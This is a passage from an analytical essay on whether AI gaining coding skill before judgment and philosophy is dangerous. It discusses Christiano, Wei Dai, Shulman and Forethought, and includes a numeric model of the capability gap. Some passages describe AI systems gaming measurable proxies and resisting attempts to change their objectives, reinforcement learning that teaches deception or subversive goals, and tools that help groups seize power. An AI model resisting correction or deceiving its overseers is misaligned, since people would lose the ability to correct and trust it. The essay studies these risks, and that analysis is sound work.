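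A system might also gain influence by trial and error, without understanding much strategy. But trial and error requires many easy attempts. A system can test a million ways of getting someone to click on a link, but it has few opportunities to practice taking over a government. The premise is therefore plausible for large, unusual plans. It is less reassuring about ordinary damage, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed.

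### The case that the order is unfavorable

The unfavorable case also has three premises:

1. Coding skill speeds up the development of all later AI, including dangerous systems.
2. Attacks are easy to practice.
3. Philosophy, foresight and institutional judgment lag when people need them most.

*How should we navigate explosive AI progress?*, from Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, supports the first premise. It argues that AI systems that improve AI algorithms could create a feedback loop strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Training a new system takes months and many experiments require a lot of computation, but Forethought thinks both obstacles may be avoidable. Forethought is more confident than Cunningham and colleagues, whose estimate did not show that coding help had already made progress self-sustaining.

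Faster programming also speeds up safety research, so it doesn't necessarily make the balance worse. One reply is that it helps some safety work more than other work. The safety trials went best where agents had a score to improve, and there is no such score for deciding what a safe system should do. This unevenness matters more if safety depends mainly on open questions rather than well-specified experiments, and researchers still dispute whether it does.

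The second premise resembles Bostrom's nanotechnology scenario, in which a destructive self-replicating machine is much easier to build than a reliable defense against it. Software is a milder case because defenders can search their own code for flaws first, although many users receive fixes slowly. Christiano adds that a serious cyberattack could turn failures in other automated systems into a disaster people can't recover from. If so, the harm from AI gaining attack skills early might depend on how much society relies on automation at the time.

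The third premises of the two cases conflict over whether the delay in AI systems' strategic ability is good or bad. The delay deprives people of good advice if AI systems share their goals, but gives them time to notice if the systems don't. Someone who is unsure whether AI systems share people's goals can reasonably want AI to become good at finding errors in a plan before it becomes good at carrying out its own plans, although the two skills may be hard to separate.

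### Getting what can be measured

Christiano's post also contains the best-known argument that hard-to-measure goals will lose out. Suppose someone wants to convince Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many messages and keep the ones that work. They can't use the same method to help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because counting votes wouldn't reveal what kind of society he wants or whether Alice would help create it.

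Machine learning makes tasks with measurable results much easier because it can search an enormous number of strategies. Christiano expects this to strengthen institutions' existing tendency to pursue what they can measure. For example, companies pursue profit as a substitute for value to customers, and police forces may try to reduce reported crimes rather than crime itself.

For example, suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and residents report 600 of them. If the police prevent half the burglaries and the reporting rate stays the same, reports fall to 300. Reports also fall to 300 if burglaries stay at 1,000 but the police make reporting so difficult that half of those 600 victims give up. A system rewarded for fewer reports would learn whichever method was easier.

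Christiano argues that people would at first notice such failures and improve the measures. As society became more complex, improving them would become too difficult for human reasoning and would require more trial and error. Powerful systems would then resist attempts to change what they were optimizing. People might get richer for a while, and they might never all agree that something had gone wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

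Christiano wrote this before RLVR became central to AI development, and his argument doesn't fit it exactly. He describes a problem that arises when people measure something that only tends to accompany what they want, but when a model proves a theorem, the trainer measures something very close to what people want. AI's lead in mathematics therefore isn't evidence for his story by itself. A stronger connection to his story is that the same training method works on any number a computer can record, including clicks and sales.

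Another reason to be less worried is that people generally notice when an optimizer has solved the wrong problem. When the mathematician George Dantzig used an early computer to choose his diet, it recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. But Dantzig could review each diet before following it, whereas an AI agent may act before anyone reviews its plan, and its mistakes may be much harder to recognize.

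Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, raised a different objection in the comments on Christiano's post. He thinks people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI and to undo problems such as manipulative social media. If they had lost the power to do this, he expects they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. He therefore thinks the slow decline in Christiano's story is unlikely to last.

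This is a strong objection to a long, stable decline, but it assumes that AI can help people see what needs fixing. If AI is slow to become useful for judgment, the repair may also be delayed. Christiano's median expectation is that people solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, and his story describes what could happen if they don't. He also conceded that the decline might look brief to an outside observer.

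### Whether AI will become good at philosophy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, worries that AI may become excellent at science while remaining poor at philosophy, by which he means questions that nobody has a well-understood method for answering. Mathematicians have axioms and proofs, and scientists have at least a rough theory of how evidence supports a hypothesis. Philosophers have nothing comparable, so methods that automate mathematics and science may not work for philosophy. Forethought's interview with him, *Could AI help solve philosophy*, discusses whether the wisdom of leading AI systems must lag dangerously behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science.

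The timing matters because rapid AI progress would force people to make unusual decisions quickly. They might have to decide whether AI systems deserve moral consideration, or whether to make a commitment that future generations couldn't reverse. An AI that follows its user's wishes might not help if the user hasn't thought carefully about such questions. In his comment on Christiano's post, Wei Dai gives the example of groups that settle different parts of the universe with their AIs' help, each building its own version of utopia. Some of these utopias might be terrible, even though the AIs did what the groups asked.

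Christiano replied that this is a separate problem from making AI try to do what people want, and that solving alignment might produce AI that helps with it. That is reasonable only if the AI can help before people make the decisions.

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic in *Can AI do philosophy?*. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet it gave them a general ability to reason that they can apply to questions about time or morality. Training AI on other tasks might produce philosophical ability in the same way. This argument depends on transfer between skills, which experiments on small models have found to vary greatly from skill to skill. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that better reasoning may only make a system's beliefs more consistent, so a system with bad starting assumptions would remain wrong.

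One proposal in the post is for human philosophers to grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, rather than on whether the philosophers agree with the conclusions. The best systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. This could work if good philosophy is easier to recognize than to produce, as it seems to be for human readers.

But mistakes could accumulate. Suppose each round has a 5% chance of rewarding persuasive but bad reasoning, and later rounds don't correct the mistake. The chance of at least one such mistake in ten rounds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Recognizing good reasoning may also stop being easier than producing it. Confirming that a chess move is the best one can take as much work as finding it, because the checker has to consider every reply. A philosophical argument can also have a long series of replies. In a Forethought podcast, Fin Moorhouse doubted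 that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works well enough.

Shulman's proposal directly uses the skew. Developers would train several systems to reason in different ways, such as by giving more weight to intuitions or to simple theories. They would test each one on mathematics, science and forecasting, then put the philosophical questions to the systems that did best. The tests would at least eliminate some bad ways of reasoning. However, two systems could forecast equally well and still disagree about whether it is wrong to create an unhappy person, and their forecasting scores would not show which was right.

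Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks AI would likely at least get closer to them than people do. These judgments are about what is possible, not when, so they don't answer Wei Dai's concern about which skill comes first. The post does give one reason to expect a short delay: philosophy requires few physical experiments, so a capable system could work on it quickly.

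### How faster research changes the gap

Suppose AI becomes excellent at coding today and, at the normal pace of research, would become equally good at judgment in three years. If AI then triples the speed of research on both skills, the gap shrinks to one year. More generally,

gap in calendar years = gap at the normal pace / speed-up of research on judgment

Coding also keeps improving during the gap. The table measures that improvement in years of progress at the normal pace.

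| Speed-up for coding | Speed-up for judgment | Length of gap | Coding progress during the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3 years | 3 years' worth |
| 3 times | 3 times | 1 year | 3 years' worth |
| 3 times | 1.5 times | 2 years | 6 years' worth |
| 3 times | None | 3 years | 9 years' worth |

Suppose a government needs two years to pass a law and hire the staff to enforce it. At the normal pace, the law takes effect a year before AI judgment catches up, but if coding and judgment both advance three times as fast, it takes effect a year after. By then, coding has made six years' worth of normal progress, and the law may be badly out of date.

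A shorter gap isn't necessarily worse. If criminals use the same tools to cause the same damage each month, they do a third as much damage over a one-year gap as over a three-year gap. But if the danger comes from new capabilities, the shorter gap is worse, because the same capabilities arrive in one year instead of three and people have less time to recover from each surprise.

An uneven speed-up is worse than an equal one because it leaves the gap longer and lets coding advance further during that time. An uneven speed-up is also quite plausible, since faster research helps most when researchers can measure whether a new method worked.

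The speed-up could be much larger than threefold. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade once it meaningfully substitutes for human researchers. If research on judgment also became ten times faster, the three-year gap would shrink to less than four months, which is too short for most legislatures to respond.

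Companies can prepare some safeguards without waiting for an AI with good judgment, however. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends such safeguards for companies whose AI agents do much of the development work. These companies should understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, even if AI does that work. They should also detect agents that badly misuse computing power, quickly tell their governments about potentially catastrophic risks, and protect their systems with strong information security.

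The three-year figure is only an illustration. There don't appear to be any published surveys or forecasts of how long judgment will trail coding, or of whether experts consider the order favorable. Forecasts of when AI will automate research don't answer either question, because the same date is compatible with a short gap or a long one. A useful survey would need to specify the alternative order and define good judgment, or its respondents would be answering different questions.

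### Training the lagging skills on purpose

People might also change the order by making the lagging skills easier to train. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends developing tools faster for forecasting, fact-checking, philosophy and negotiation, as well as for safety research and detecting dangerous diseases. If a dangerous capability were due in 24 months and a tool for managing it in 26, getting the tool just three months sooner would reverse the order.

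Forethought suggests collecting better training data and building reliable ways to score the work. One idea is to collect known mistakes in people's decisions. A trainer could give a model the documents a committee had before making a bad decision and reward it for finding the error that investigators later identified. That would make part of judgment checkable. But the collection would contain only mistakes that somebody noticed, and a model might learn to look for the kinds of errors that official reports usually mention.

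Other suggestions don't involve training. Organizations could persuade AI companies to reserve computing power for these tools, or make the tools easier to use so that people adopt them as soon as they work. Forethought thinks around 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on this area.

If skills transfer well, however, general progress may even out the capability profile and make this effort unnecessary. Companies may also build the most profitable tools without it. In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that either could reduce the benefit of their proposal. They recommend choosing tools that the market neglects and work that will remain useful with newer models, such as high-quality datasets. They add that a temporary lead can still be valuable if it comes at a crucial time. This is a good answer if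 someone can predict when that time will come, which is difficult.

A deeper objection is that nobody can steer technology reliably. According to one critic, *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that people can't easily predict what a technology will do, that dangerous technologies can also protect us, and that the people doing the steering have mixed motives. The critic finds these arguments somewhat weak. They do count against confident plans to rearrange the whole order of AI development, but much less against building a better test for a forecasting tool that people already want.

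Better judgment could also increase the danger. Forethought warns that coordination tools could help a small group seize and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could help someone extort opponents. A system that gives excellent strategic advice to a government can also give it to a dictator. Developers can reduce this risk by starting with narrower tools, such as those that check facts or find mistakes in a plan, though these would still help a dictator somewhat.

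Work on these tools might speed up AI in general. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think this effect would be small for something like a negotiation tool, which is far from the main work of AI development. For tools that automate research, they say any general speed-up should count as a drawback. They prefer speeding up helpful tools to slowing down harmful ones because one group can build a tool alone, whereas a delay usually requires agreement among competitors.

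The training method also matters. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that reinforcement learning that directly targets behavior may be more likely to give a system subversive goals than methods that don't directly optimize its high-level planning. Rewarding a model for winning thousands of simulated negotiations could therefore teach it to deceive as well as to exercise good judgment. They consider agents built from language models and ordinary software a safer starting point, because people can see more of how such agents work. A developer who wanted better strategic advice might start with these agents and use reinforcement learning mainly for narrower skills such as forecasting.
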